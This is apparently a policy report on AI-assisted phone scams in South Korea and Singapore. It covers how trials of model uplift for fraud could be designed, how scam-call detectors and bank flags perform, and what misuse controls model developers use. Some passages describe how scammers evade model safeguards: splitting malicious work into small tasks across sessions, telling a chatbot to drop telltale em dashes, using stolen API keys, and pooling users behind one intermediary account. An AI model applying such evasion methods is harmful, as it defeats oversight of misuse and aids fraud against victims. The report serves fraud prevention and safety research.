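Native raters are the cheapest option and the most direct test of whether a text could pass as an insider's. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends hiding from raters which group each text came from, shuffling the order and checking that raters agree. Stated intentions are also easy to collect, but *Compliance with mass marketing solicitation*, a study of prize scams that relied on them, could not verify that anyone would have phoned to claim the prize.

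A harmless request is better evidence, but researchers usually make it in the name of an invented body. Yu and colleagues created a "US Retirement Protection Task Force" and thought the unfamiliar name probably made their estimates too low. In a study of local uplift, an invented agency could also make D too small, because a model's information about how Korean prosecutors contact people wouldn't apply to an agency that doesn't exist.

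A real institution could solve this by letting researchers imitate it. In Braunschweig, the generic human-written email posed as a message about the university's file-sharing service, as part of training the university had approved. A Korean bank could allow a similar test on its own staff, although bank staff probably know more about fraud than most victims do.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest testing whether a proxy predicts results on similar tasks before relying on it. In their example, a proxy passes if it explains more than a quarter of the variation, which could leave almost three quarters unexplained. For fraud, police could run a stricter check without creating new scams by asking raters to score messages from old cases, then seeing whether the scores predict which targets paid.

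None of these proxies covers the fear and isolation that Korean gangs rely on. Long relationships are also hard to test. Gressel and colleagues limited their chat experiment to seven days partly because participants might become emotionally attached. If a trial of opening messages found no uplift, that would therefore be weak evidence about what a model adds later in a scam.

### Adding time and cost

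A separate task should measure live replies. The time it takes to write an opening message isn't very informative, because a gang can reuse the message. To avoid deceiving anyone, research staff could play doubtful targets and send questions in Korean, while writers with and without a model handle as many conversations as they can.

Researchers could then combine speed with success:

Successes per hour = conversations per hour × success rate

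Cost per success = hourly cost of worker and tools / successes per hour

Suppose a control writer finishes 6 conversations an hour and 12% succeed, while a writer using a model finishes 10 and 20% succeed. Successes per hour rise from 0.72 to 2, a factor of 2.8, while the success rate alone rises by a factor of 1.7. If an hour costs $3 without the model and $3.50 with it, the cost per success falls from $4.17 to $1.75. These figures leave out payment and cash-out.

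### Consent and debriefing

Readers can't behave naturally if they know which message is the test. Earlier studies have handled consent in different ways. Participants in *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype* gave written consent to a study of how well they "understand themselves and others", but researchers did not tell them to expect simulated phishing. In Braunschweig, Czybik and colleagues sought no individual consent, and employees could not opt out. The researchers argued that the added risk was minimal because staff would have received generic phishing tests anyway.

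Yu and colleagues had ethics approval, and their participants had already joined a long-term study of ageing, but the researchers did not ask them for further consent to the fake calls. The participants were about 86 on average, and 82 of them had dementia. The researchers planned to explain the deception afterwards, but the pandemic disrupted this, and they had not finished when they published almost two years after the calls.

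General consent in advance is better for a trial of local uplift, because people can decline and researchers can screen out those whom the deception might harm. Researchers should explain the deception immediately afterwards. Akbulut and colleagues did this with a video and written text, and used a compulsory quiz to check that participants had understood. They also stopped participants from leaving the browser window during the study, so that nobody could find out that the charities were fictitious. A fraud trial should avoid that restriction if possible, since checking a claim elsewhere is one of the main ways people protect themselves.

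### Would the trial create usable scams?

A successful trial would leave researchers with hundreds of messages and a record of which ones worked best on South Koreans, which a gang would pay for. The outsiders would also have practised impersonating officials in messages to South Koreans, with a bonus for doing it well.

The list would add little to the scripts that established gangs have already used on thousands of victims. The messages would ask for nothing of value and contain no threats, payment instructions or ways to cash out. But this argument is weaker for newcomers, who have no scripts of their own, and for countries that fluent scammers have not yet reached. The first trials should therefore run where the scam is already common, as it is in South Korea, and stop at a single harmless request. A realistic fake-prosecutor script that runs for days would be too dangerous to develop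 and test this way.

Only the research team and ethics reviewers should also have access to all of the scripts. Raters should see only the messages they judge, and readers only the messages they receive. Police and bank fraud teams could get a description of the weaknesses the trial found. Czybik and colleagues had people review every email before sending it, removed four, and did not release the code that generated the emails.

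But secrecy makes a trial harder to trust. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that developers' reports often leave out whether participants had a day or a week for a task. Publishing the method, the sample sizes and the success rate for each group would avoid that problem without revealing the scripts. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that government AI safety institutes keep confidential copies of research plans and review them before data collection begins. The institutes could later inspect the scripts and confirm the published results, and the researchers could then delete the scripts.

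## Detecting scam calls and stopping payments in South Korea and Singapore

Police, phone companies and banks can interrupt a scam without knowing whether a person or a language model wrote the caller's lines. In South Korea, phones warn their owners during suspicious calls, carriers cut off scammers' numbers within minutes, and banks hold suspicious payments. In Singapore, police can also stop victims from sending money, even when the victims insist. Losses have fallen in both countries, by more than half in South Korea, but it is hard to tell which measures are responsible.

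### How a phone recognises a scam

The phone company KT's detector turns a call into text as people speak, then uses a small language model to look for statements typical of financial fraud. Mobile World Live reports that this happens on the phone itself, so the conversation doesn't have to travel over the network. That protects privacy, but the model must be small enough to run on a phone. KT planned to release the detector through WhoWho, a spam-blocking app with 6 million users.

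A detector is most useful if it identifies a scam before the call ends, because victims often transfer money while the scammer is still talking. The system in *Towards Reliable and Practical Phishing Detection* (Cho and Seo, 2025) adds 16 tokens (words or parts of words) to the transcript at a time and reassesses the whole conversation so far after each addition. A caller who claims to be a prosecutor may be genuine, but the claim becomes much more suspicious if the caller then asks about bank balances.

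Since December 2025, Samsung phones and the phone apps of South Korea's three main carriers have also warned users of suspected scams during calls, according to *보이스피싱 피해 10개월째 감소…피해액 43%↓* (박, 2026). ZDNet Korea's *삼성전자·국과수, 목소리 지문으로 보이스피싱 탐지* (2026) reports that regulators have allowed Samsung and the National Forensic Service to test scam detection by voiceprint, the measurable characteristics of a person's voice. The three carriers already run similar trials.

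A voiceprint can identify a known scammer who has switched to a new story. But a gang could get around it by hiring new callers or using a new synthetic voice. Changing the voice would not affect a detector that analyzes the transcript, so it makes sense for phones to use both methods.

### The shortage of genuine official calls

KT used anonymised scam-call transcripts from the National Forensic Service to improve the speech recognition and the language model. A detector also needs examples of harmless calls, and suitable ones are harder to find.

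Cho and Seo built their collection from 449,118 calls and text messages that the public reported to the police and the Korea Internet & Security Agency between August 2022 and June 2023. Removing duplicates left about 94,600, of which fewer than 3,000 were calls. For comparison, they collected harmless calls and messages that resembled scams in subject and vocabulary, such as genuine loan offers.

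A small model trained on these lookalikes classified 85% of a difficult set of calls correctly. The same model did worse than guessing when its harmless examples came only from a public collection of ordinary conversations. It had presumably learned to tell talk about money from talk about other things, which doesn't help distinguish a scam call from a real bank's call.

The detectors also had trouble with scam stories that were not in their training data. A model trained on calls from fake banks classified 88% of calls correctly in a test on fake officials, but a model trained on fake officials managed only 55% in a test on fake banks, barely better than guessing. A different training method raised the 55% to 79% but lowered the 88% to 76%. Gangs change their stories, so detectors need a steady supply of recent calls to train on.

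*SCRIPTMIND* built its training data from older material, 571 fake-prosecutor cases from 2015 to 2019. The researchers cut these into 11,356 partial conversations and labelled each with the scammer's next line and that line's purpose. They added the same number of conversations in which a real police officer summons someone, for a total of 22,712 examples. They trained several open-weight models on this data to detect scams, predict the next line and explain the caller's intention.

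EEVE-Korean, which has about 11 billion parameters, performed best. The published false-alarm rates are shares of all test conversations, about half of which appear to have been genuine. The last column below therefore doubles those rates to estimate the share of genuine conversations wrongly flagged as scams.

| Model | Classified correctly | Genuine calls labelled as scams |
|---|---|---|
| EEVE-Korean, before training | 71% | 42% |
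| EEVE-Korean, after training | 98% | 2% |
| EXAONE 3.5 (2.4 billion parameters), after training | 94% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 70% | 58% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 67% | 66% |

The commercial models missed almost no scams, but they misclassified many real police officers as fraudsters. They were not trained for this task and are now well out of date, so the table is weak evidence of what a current commercial model could do. It does show that a small model can become good at a narrow local task if it has local data. The researchers intend models of EEVE-Korean's size for police servers. A phone would need a model closer to EXAONE's size, and EXAONE raised six times as many false alarms.

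The 98% is probably too optimistic. The paper prints two examples of genuine calls in full, and in both a Sergeant Lee Cheol-soo calls about a drunk-driving case, once from a police station in Seoul and once from another city. The researchers seem to have written the genuine calls to a template, so a model could do well by recognising the template. A call from a real investigator about a suspicious bank account would be a much harder test.

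Cho and Seo also had too few recordings of real officials' calls. Their difficult test set included 183 calls from fake officials, but they had to use other harmless calls for comparison. The police could help by recording real interview requests, with consent, and removing the personal details. Without such recordings, nobody can say how often a detector would wrongly flag a real investigator's call as a scam.

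A larger model will not necessarily solve these problems. *Towards Safer Calls for Everyone* (Kang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested open models on four tasks involving Korean phone conversations. Some of the larger models did consistently well on several tasks, but models of every size were poor at identifying a call's topic and the structure of its dialogue. Recognizing a scam that unfolds in stages depends partly on following that structure.

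### Do warnings make people more suspicious?

A correct warning helps only if the person on the phone believes it. *SCRIPTMIND* tested this with the staged fake-prosecutor call described earlier. The main analysis covered 90 adults aged 20 to 59, in three groups of 30. One group received no warnings. Another saw a single alert in the fourth stage, when the caller asks about money. The third saw the model's prediction of the caller's next line throughout the call, along with the police logo, an alert sound and a message that the call was a scam.

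After each stage, participants rated the caller from 1 to 7. Scores of 1 to 3 meant a real investigator, 4 meant "not sure", and 5 to 7 meant a scammer.

| Stage | No warning | Single warning | Repeated predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A fake case | 5.07 | 5.40 | 5.63 |
| 2. The victim's involvement | 4.80 | 4.77 | 5.60 |
| 3. A recorded interview | 4.13 | 3.87 | 4.63 |
| 4. Financial information | 5.23 | 6.00 | 6.27 |
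| 5. A summons | 4.43 | 5.63 | 5.73 |

The data support the researchers' conclusion that repeated predictions work, but not their conclusion that a single warning does not. The three groups differed significantly in stages 4 and 5 (p = 0.039 and 0.024), but in both stages the single warning did almost as well as the predictions.

The single warning appeared to fail because the researchers averaged suspicion over all five stages, although that group didn't see the warning until the fourth. In the fifth stage, its members were 1.2 points more suspicious than people who received no warning. T-tests calculated from the published averages give p ≈ 0.02 for the fifth stage and p ≈ 0.07 for the fourth, where the evidence is weaker.

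The predictions may still have an advantage early in the call, before the victim has revealed anything. In the second and third stages, people who saw them were about 0.8 points more suspicious than those who had not yet received their single warning. With 30 people per group, that gap could easily be due to chance. The predictions also came with a logo, a sound and an explicit statement that the call was a scam. A fair test would include another group that got all of these without the predictions.

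In the third row, people who had seen repeated messages telling them that the call was a scam still gave an average score of 4.63, not far above "not sure", which is worrying for anyone designing such warnings. The researchers had also selected predictions that proved accurate, so a real system would sometimes do worse. A scammer who knows about the warnings could also prepare the victim for them, for example by saying that a security app often misidentifies official calls.

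The researchers kept the model inside a closed police network because criminals could use it to generate scammers' lines. This lets the police control the model, but outside researchers can't check its results.

### What five banks flagged

If the victim believes the caller, the bank may be the last organisation able to prevent the loss. Banks' fraud detection software compares each transaction and the customer's activity with patterns that suggest fraud. The Korea Times' *Voice phishing cases detected by major banks double in 2025* (2026) gives figures for South Korea's five major commercial banks.

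| Suspected voice phishing transactions | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the system | 796,000 | 1.11 million |
| Temporary action by the bank | 125,000 | 157,000 |
| Confirmed as fraud after that action | 4,343 | 8,760 |
| Confirmed, as a share of flagged | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Confirmed, as a share of those acted on | 3.5% | 5.6% |

The 0.8% does not mean that the other 99.2% of flags were errors. The banks took no temporary action on about 953,000 of the flagged transactions in 2025, so any fraud among them could not appear in the last count. Some victims never report the fraud. Others stop the payment themselves when the bank calls, or insist the payment is genuine because the scammer has told them what to say. Several flags may also concern the same victim.

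Many flags must nevertheless have been false alarms, because the banks interrupted about 17 other transactions for each confirmed fraud in 2025. That ratio may be acceptable when a fake prosecutor takes tens of millions of won from a typical victim, but some of those other transactions were payments for hospital bills or deposits on flats.

Both shares rose between 2024 and 2025, which suggests that the systems became more accurate. The shares could also have risen because a larger proportion of transactions was fraudulent, since voice phishing was still increasing for most of 2025. The figures don't include how many fraudulent payments the systems missed, which matters most to victims.

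### Cutting off the numbers

South Korean police used to need two or three days to get a scammer's phone number suspended. Since November 2025, they have been able to block a number's incoming and outgoing calls within ten minutes and keep them blocked for seven days. 박's September article reports that police, carriers, Samsung and the Korea Internet & Security Agency had blocked 115,088 numbers this way. *보이스피싱 번호 24시간 내 끊는다…중앙전파관리소 시스템 개편* (박, 2026) reports that a separate government system, for numbers used in crimes including phishing and illegal lending, was due to start suspending numbers within 24 hours at the end of August.

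Scam numbers need to be blocked quickly because they are cheap to replace. A gang that can use one number for three days may call hundreds of people before losing it. If the number is blocked ten minutes after the first report, the gang needs many more SIM cards to make as many calls. Blocking still depends on someone reporting the number. A national response centre that opened in October 2025 takes reports around the clock and answers 98% of them, up from about 60% under the old arrangements.

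Police also target the relays that disguise foreign calls as domestic ones. In October 2026, police in Daegu announced that they had caught 17 people who ran them in 13 flats and guesthouses. Seoul Shinmun's *해외 보이스피싱 번호가 ‘010’ 둔갑… 불법 중계기 운영한 일당 덜미* (2026) puts the victims' losses at 340 million won. An automatically generated entry in an incident database, OECD's *AI-Assisted Crackdown on Phone Number Spoofing Reduces Phishing Scams in South Korea*, describes a much larger operation in which police used KT's AI to find relays in telecom data, seized 5,580 devices and arrested 84 suspects.

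Relays are still in use, and *Why Can’t Telco Stop ‘010’ Voice Phishing Calls?* (Kim, 2026) reports that carriers still faced criticism in November for failing to block these calls effectively. A relay call is harder to block than an obviously foreign one because it reaches the victim from a Korean SIM card, so carriers have to look for unusual behaviour, such as one location making far more calls than a household would.

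Phone companies can also look for the malicious apps that intercept victims' calls. OECD's *AI System Prevents Large-Scale Voice Phishing Losses in South Korea*, another automatically generated entry, credits SK Telecom and the police with finding 475 criminal servers and protecting 643 people in three months. It estimates that this work prevents losses of 163.8 billion won a year. At the same pace, the work would protect about 2,570 people a year, so the estimate implies that each would otherwise have lost about 64 million won. That is more than the average victim lost at the time, and some of the 643 would probably have lost nothing anyway, so the true saving is likely to be smaller.

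### Why did Korean losses fall?

Between October 2025 and July 2026, South Korea recorded 12,554 cases of voice phishing, 39.9% fewer than in the same months a year earlier. Losses fell by 43.2%, from 1.11 trillion won to 632 billion. *캄보디아발 보이스피싱, 1년 만에 절반으로 '뚝'* (박, 2026) reports a steeper fall for January to October 2026, with cases down 49.3% from a year earlier, to 10,118, and losses down 58%, to 443.5 billion won.

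In its September review, the government credited prevention, including blocking numbers and sharing data on suspected scams. In November, the police credited a joint Korean-Cambodian squad, which had arrested 289 people in its first year. Both explanations could be right, though each organisation has an interest in promoting its own.

The timing of the fall is only weak evidence of what caused it. Losses began to fall year on year in October 2025, before the squad began regular work and emergency blocking started, but monthly losses did not drop sharply until later. The middle row below is the 1.2578 trillion won that The Korea Daily gave for all of 2025, minus the losses for January to October.

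| Period | Average losses per month |
|---|---|
| January to October 2025 | 106 billion won |
| November and December 2025 | 101 billion won |
| January to October 2026 | 44 billion won |

If the two sources count losses in the same way, the early falls mostly reflect very high losses at the end of 2024. The real drop came in 2026, just after emergency blocking (November), warnings on phones (December) and the Cambodian squad (December) had begun. Because these measures started within about a month of each other, it is almost impossible to separate their effects using national totals.

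Smaller comparisons could separate the effects of the phone warnings and the squad. If the warnings worked, losses should have fallen more among people whose phones have them than among people of the same age whose phones don't. If the squad worked, calls from Cambodia should have fallen more than calls from China or Vietnam. The police probably have enough case files to check both.

Banks, phone companies and investigators shared 463,000 pieces of information about suspected scams through an AI platform, and the government says this prevented losses of 66.4 billion won by July. Total losses fell by 481 billion won over the same ten months, so even if that estimate is accurate, the platform explains only about 14% of the fall.

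There is some direct evidence that police pressure made it harder for gangs to hire Koreans. In September, the squad raided two houses in Sihanoukville, a Cambodian port, and arrested 35 people, five of them South Korean. A Chinese middle manager told police that the group had been too afraid of the squad to recruit Koreans until recently. This is the account of one suspect, who had reasons to flatter the police, but it suggests that the gang still needed Koreans in 2026, when anyone could use a language model that writes fluent Korean.

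Some of the fraud may have continued in other forms. The government treats investment chat rooms and romance scams as newer types of crime, so the voice phishing totals may not include them. Between 30 June and 21 August 2026, banks took temporary measures in 6,914 cases after reports of these newer scams. Police also see signs that gangs are regrouping in small cells after the raids on large compounds.

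The fall is nevertheless strong evidence, as are the smaller falls in Singapore and Taiwan, that AI does not make fraud rise everywhere. AI could still have helped the scammers, because losses might have fallen further without it. But the other changes together had a larger effect than any such help.

### Stopping a payment the victim wants to make

Scam cases in Singapore also fell, by 27.6% in 2025, to 37,308. In the first half of 2026 they fell by another 14.4%, and losses fell by 17.9% to S$410.6 million (about 320 million US dollars). The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) attributes the improvement partly to a better system for disrupting scams, new restrictions on people who help scammers move money, and orders requiring Apple, Google and Meta to act against impersonation scams.

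However, cases in which scammers posed as government officials rose by 123.6% in 2025, according to The Online Citizen's *Scam cases in Singapore fall 27.6 per cent in first recorded decrease* (2026). In the first half of 2026, victims lost S$90.8 million to these scams, more than a fifth of all scam losses. Chua reports that four in ten victims were 65 or older. Nearly all cases began with a call from someone claiming to represent a bank, phone company, other financial institution or the government. As in Japan's fake-police scams, the first caller typically transfers the victim to a supposed official.

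About eight in ten scam victims in Singapore sent the money themselves. Stronger passwords and login checks do little to protect them, because the account holder is making the payment. Some victims refuse to believe the police or their families when told they are being scammed, and the Protection from Scams Act, in force since July 2025, is meant for them.

Singapore's Protection from Scams Act lets a police officer issue a restriction order to one or more banks. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of the Protection From Scams Act* (2025) explains that the officer must reasonably believe that a person will transfer money to a scammer, or withdraw cash or borrow for a scammer's benefit. LawPlayer's *Meaning and scope of restriction orders* states that the banks may not let the person move or withdraw money or draw on credit while the order is in force. The order must also be necessary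 to protect the victim, taking into account how long police, relatives or charities need to reduce the risk.

An order lasts up to 30 days, and police can extend it up to five times, for a maximum of 180 days. The law firm Rajah & Tann Asia notes that victims can apply to the police for money for daily expenses and bills. They can also appeal to the Commissioner of Police, whose decision is final, but the order stays in force during the appeal.

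Police had issued only two orders by 20 August 2025, seven weeks after the Act came into force, according to The Star's *Scam victims in Singapore lost S$456mil in first half of 2025* (2025). At the rate of the previous six months, about 5,500 scam cases would have occurred in those weeks. So few orders can't explain a fall in national losses, though the possibility of an order may help police persuade some victims to stop sending money.

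The Act also covers only bank accounts and credit, so a victim who has already bought cryptocurrency or withdrawn cash can still hand it over. Cryptocurrency accounted for about a fifth of Singapore's scam losses in 2025.

### Whose decision is it?

The main objection to restriction orders is that they take control of money away from adults who have committed no crime. Vixio, which covers financial regulation, emphasises that police can freeze a victim's accounts without consent. The person may also be right that the payment is legitimate, because someone who sends money to a partner abroad or puts savings into a risky but genuine business can look much like a scam victim. No court approves the order, and the appeal goes to the head of the same police force that issued it.

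The case for the orders is that the victim is mistaken about who is receiving the money. A person who sends savings to a fake prosecutor for checking wants to keep them safe, and stopping the payment does that. This argument is strongest for impersonation scams, where a call to the real agency can settle the facts. It is weaker for romance scams, because some victims want to keep sending money even after hearing that the relationship may be false.

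The safeguards address part of the objection. China Daily (2025) reports that police may issue an order only after other attempts to convince the person have failed. If the police are mistaken, a 30-day pause does limited harm, but a six-month one could cause someone to lose a house purchase or a business. Allowing appeals to a judge would be a better check on the longer extensions, and it need not delay the first order.

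The Parliament of Singapore's *Scams Countermeasures and Other Matters Bill* (2026) would extend the police's powers. It would require banks to disclose the names and contact details of people who must be notified of an order, and create orders to limit services or disable accounts that enable scams. The new orders would restrict the tools that scammers use, so they raise fewer questions about the victim's autonomy.

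Singapore restricts money mules, the people who lend scammers a bank account or phone line. Under a framework introduced in phases from October 2025, mules can lose access to online banking, cash machines and cards, according to The Star's *Singapore cracks down on ‘scam mules’ as losses persist* (2025). They may also be unable to get a new phone line. These penalties make it harder for scammers to withdraw stolen money, but they could be unfairly harsh on young people who answered an advertisement for easy work without understanding what it involved.

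### Who bears the loss?

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework sets out when a bank or phone company must compensate a scam victim. The Monetary Authority of Singapore and the country's telecom regulator introduced it in December 2024. It covers phishing in which a victim enters login details on a fake website or app and the scammer uses them to make unauthorised payments.

The framework gives banks duties such as sending alerts about outgoing payments, delaying risky transactions after someone sets up a new digital security token, and letting customers freeze their accounts at any hour. Phone companies must block certain fraudulent text messages. If the bank failed in a duty, it bears the loss. If the bank complied but the phone company did not, the phone company pays. If both complied, the victim bears the loss.

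The framework as introduced does not cover payments the victim authorised. A Singaporean who transfers savings to a fake police officer gets nothing under it, however convincing the story was.

| | Protection from Scams Act | Shared Responsibility Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Prevent a loss | Decide who bears a loss |
| Typical case | A victim who insists on paying a fake official | A victim who enters a password on a fake bank website |
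| Payments the victim authorises | Police can block them in advance | Not covered |
| Who decides | A police officer | Banks and phone companies, by checking their duties |

About eight in ten victims send the money themselves, so the framework does not cover most of them. If language models help scammers persuade people, that would also lead mainly to payments that victims make themselves. The victims would then bear the losses, and banks and phone companies would have little financial reason to prevent them.

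Extending the framework to authorised payments would give banks that reason. A bank that might have to repay S$40,000 would check an elderly customer's sudden transfer to a stranger more carefully. Banks could reasonably object that they can't know what their customers are thinking, that scams often begin on phone networks or social media platforms they don't control, and that criminals could pose as victims to claim compensation.

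Making banks liable for every missed scam would also burden customers, because banks would have a reason to hold more legitimate payments. South Korea's banks already interrupt about 17 other transactions for each fraud they confirm. A narrower rule could make a bank pay only if it ignored clear warning signs, such as a customer emptying a savings account during a long phone call. For this rule to work, phone companies and banks would have to share information quickly, as they already do in South Korea.

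## What model developers can restrict without blocking fraud prevention

A bank can step in only when the victim is about to pay. The company that runs a language model may have records of the scam weeks earlier, when a scammer is still using the model to translate small talk, and it can refuse to help, close the account or warn other companies. But police, banks and anti-fraud charities send models many of the same requests, so a developer that judges requests by their wording alone will either help many scammers or turn away many people trying to stop them. It can do better by also considering who is asking, how the account is used over time and where the messages go.

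### What fraud prevention asks of a model

Developers of scam-call detectors need recent examples of both scam calls and genuine official calls. These are scarce in South Korea, and a model could write both. Banks may want realistic exercises for their staff, or for older customers who agree to take part. City offices translate warnings for foreign residents, and a useful warning must describe the scam in enough detail for readers to recognise it. Police who have seized a script may want to translate it, list its stages or compare it with another gang's script.

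Chatbots that waste scammers' time require the most from a model, because they have to deceive a real person. Fulcrum's *Using Large Language Models to Disrupt Scammers in Southeast Asia* describes Western Amber, a system built by the YouTuber Kitboga and his team. It phones known scam centres, posing as an elderly victim in voices based on recordings of volunteers, and can handle several calls at once. One of its characters, a would-be author, kept a fake publishing salesperson on the line for an hour.

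Fulcrum argues that governments in Southeast Asia could also use scam-baiting chatbots, and suggests the Singapore Police Force as a candidate. The chatbots' characters would have to speak Malay, Mandarin and local dialects, and resemble the people scammers in the region target, so they need much the same localisation as a scam.

The benefit is uncertain, because Fulcrum doesn't estimate how many real victims an hour of wasted calling spares. If compounds automate first contact, a wasted reply will cost them a fraction of a cent and take none of a worker's time. Fulcrum warns that scammers may adapt and that some scam operations have links to prominent politicians, which could cause diplomatic trouble. Trafficked workers may also answer the calls, and their bosses may beat them for missing a quota, a risk Fulcrum doesn't mention. Police should consider who works at a site before they flood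 it with calls.

### The same request from both sides

| Request | A scammer's purpose | A preventer's purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Translate a Japanese chat about an investment into Chinese | Understand a target's reply | Help an investigator read a victim's phone |
| Continue a call from a supposed prosecutor | Give a new caller something to say | Train a detector to predict the next line |
| Find what would make a Korean reader doubt a bank's message | Remove the mistakes | List them in a public warning |
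| Write to bank employees as their IT department | Steal passwords | Run an exercise the bank ordered |
| Play a hesitant older person on the phone | Train compound workers | Train bank staff, or keep a scammer talking |

The two requests in every row could be identical. Asking users to state their purpose helps little, since a scammer can claim to work for a bank. Some requests don't mention the subject of the scam. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025) describes fake recruiters who gave Claude badly written English and asked for a version that sounded like a native speaker's, which an honest job applicant might also request.

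Four other kinds of evidence can help separate the two sides:

- **Identity.** A confirmed police unit or bank is much less likely to be committing fraud than an anonymous user. But most people who ask whether a message is a scam have no institution behind them, so a missing credential is not a reason for suspicion.
- **Volume.** A compound worker may keep dozens of chats going through a long shift. A detector developer may generate even more text, but usually in batches rather than one reply at a time as targets answer.
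- **Live targets.** Fresh replies from many strangers, each followed by a request for the next message, suggest that someone is using the text on real people. A phishing exercise has real recipients too, but they all belong to the organisation that ordered it.
- **Payment details.** A real account number in a message the user is about to send is more worrying than one in a message the user has received. Training examples for a detector can use invented numbers.

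Even a combination of these signals can mislead, because an honest exporter also translates messages from strangers and sends them payment details. Di Girolamo found that the makers of the KT and 007TG tools marketed them as software for Chinese businesses expanding abroad. The model developer needs evidence of something an honest exporter would not do. Users in the Poipet network that OpenAI banned, for example, also created fake dating profiles, forged passports, and told targets to send screenshots of their transfers.

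### What the rules allow

Four large American developers ban fraud. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation". Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans scams, phishing, social engineering (manipulating people into giving access or information) and fake documents. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) prohibits frauds, scams and deceptive impersonation. Meta's *Acceptable Use Policy* for Llama 3, one of its older open-weight models, bans furthering fraud and impersonating people without consent.

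The policies differ more in what they allow for fraud prevention. Google may allow exceptions for educational or scientific reasons, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. OpenAI may grant exceptions to specific partners case by case. Anthropic permits fraud detection on financial accounts whose holders have agreed to it. The computer intrusion section of Anthropic's policy exempts authorised security testing, but the fraud section has no similar exemption for a bank that wants to rehearse a scam with its own staff.

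Rules written for other purposes also affect fraud prevention. Anthropic requires authorisation to train an AI model on Claude's output, so developers would need it to train a detector on synthetic scam calls generated by Claude. OpenAI's restriction covers only models meant to replace its own, which probably excludes a small scam detector on a phone.

Police face separate limits. OpenAI must review and approve any law enforcement use. Anthropic allows law enforcement agencies to use Claude for legal research and analysis but forbids using it to suggest whom to investigate or charge. A Korean officer could probably ask Claude to label the stages of a seized script, but not to rank the suspects named in it. Anthropic can agree to different terms with some government customers.

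Developers' rules restrict scam-baiting chatbots more than other fraud-prevention tools. Anthropic bans bots that convince people they are talking to a human, and Meta's rules for Llama 3 forbid presenting its output as human-made. OpenAI prohibits users of ChatGPT agent, its tool for carrying out tasks online, from concealing the role of AI. Google bans claims of human authorship that are meant to deceive, though its public-benefit exception could apply. These rules protect ordinary people from deceptive bots, but none makes a specific exception for deceiving a scammer. A police force that wanted its own Western Amber would need special permission from most of these companies.

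### Six controls compared

| Control | What it could catch | What it misses | Whom it burdens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing requests | An open request for a fake summons | Ordinary chat to translate; work split into small tasks | Trainers, detector developers, victims seeking advice |
| Filtering messages | Threats and payment demands in languages the filter handles well | Affection and small talk; unfamiliar local wording | Speakers of languages it handles badly |
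| Judging whole conversations | A romance that turns to investment | Chats pasted in one line at a time; later stages handled elsewhere | Couples and friends with unusual but honest chats |
| Watching accounts over time | One user with many personas and targets | New accounts, stolen access, software that pools many users | Exporters, translators, trafficked workers |
| Sharing leads | One network active on several services | Companies outside the exchange; privately run models | People wrongly flagged on several services at once |
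| Verified access | Nothing directly, but it lets the other controls be stricter | Dishonest insiders and stolen accounts | Small charities and independent researchers |

Refusals work best when a request's harmful purpose is obvious. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes an Iranian user who built spying tools with Claude. The model refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic's safeguards were less consistent when the user split the work into small tasks across later sessions. That case involved malware, but a worker in a scam compound who pastes in one line of chat at a time also splits up the work, without intending to.

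Filters that read single messages have the same weakness, as the romance-scam test showed. Account monitoring can connect messages that look harmless separately. Anthropic uses classifiers to spot potentially harmful requests and replies, and software that summarises large numbers of conversations to reveal patterns. A support page for Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes a mix of automated systems and human review. Summaries work well for translated scams, because a user who poses as five different women is suspicious in Thai or Japanese even if every line is harmless. The drawback is that the company analyses a great many private conversations, most of them innocent.

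When scammers use a model through an intermediary, thousands of users may look like a single customer to the developer. Anthropic (2025) reported on a romance-scam bot powered by AI models. According to the press report *‘Vibe-hacking’ is now a top AI threat*, the bot had more than 10,000 monthly users on Telegram, advertised Claude as a "high EQ model" and helped scammers write to victims in the United States, Japan and Korea. Closing the bot owner's account could cut off all of these users, but only until the owner finds another account or model.

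Di Girolamo recommends identity checks for API customers and suggests that makers of translation software track the volume and origin of requests. Identity checks would make it riskier to sell scam software, but they wouldn't affect workers who use ChatGPT by hand. They also wouldn't stop people with stolen API keys, such as the hackers in Anthropic's September report who used a victim's key for about three weeks. The origin of a request is less useful because the 007TG suite included a service for routing traffic through other countries. Tracking origin could miss scammers who paid for that service and cast suspicion on honest translators in Cambodia.

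OpenAI observed in October 2025 that scam networks, especially large ones, tend to restart after a ban with some changes to their behaviour. Some operators in Cambodia told ChatGPT to leave out em dashes, apparently because readers had come to associate them with AI. Quirks of style are therefore a poor basis for detection, since a user can remove them with one instruction. Requests to translate targets' replies are a more durable signal, because scammers can't give them up as easily.

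Sharing leads helps because each company has a different part of the evidence. A messaging service has records of which accounts contact strangers, while a model developer has the drafts and translations. OpenAI found the Poipet network through a lead from WhatsApp, then passed further signs of it to other companies and the authorities.

Companies are exchanging more information about scams. In March, Meta (2026) announced that it had signed a voluntary accord against online scams, and named OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and seven other companies as members. Anthropic is not on that list, but it said in its September report that it shares intelligence with other companies and the authorities where appropriate. Meta also exchanges information with more than 50 financial institutions through a programme called FIRE. According to Meta's *Scams Are Bad for Business* (2025), the programme has led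 to the removal of tens of thousands of accounts, profiles and pages.

That is less than 1% of the 10.9 million Facebook and Instagram accounts linked to scam centres that Meta removed in 2025 (Meta, *Fighting Scammers and Protecting People With New Technology and Partnerships*, 2026). Leads from banks may still be unusually valuable, because a bank often knows that someone has lost money. Neither figure measures how many scammers opened new accounts.

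The companies' threat reports can't fill that gap. Anthropic's September report lists scams and fraud as one of seven areas of misuse and includes a network of fake dating apps. But Anthropic selected its cases because they were notable and new, so they don't show how common each kind of scam is. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) has sections on criminal scam syndicates and on a "fraud attack chain". A standard format for reporting abuse, which Di Girolamo also recommends, would make it easier to trace a network across companies.

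### Verified access, mostly for cybersecurity

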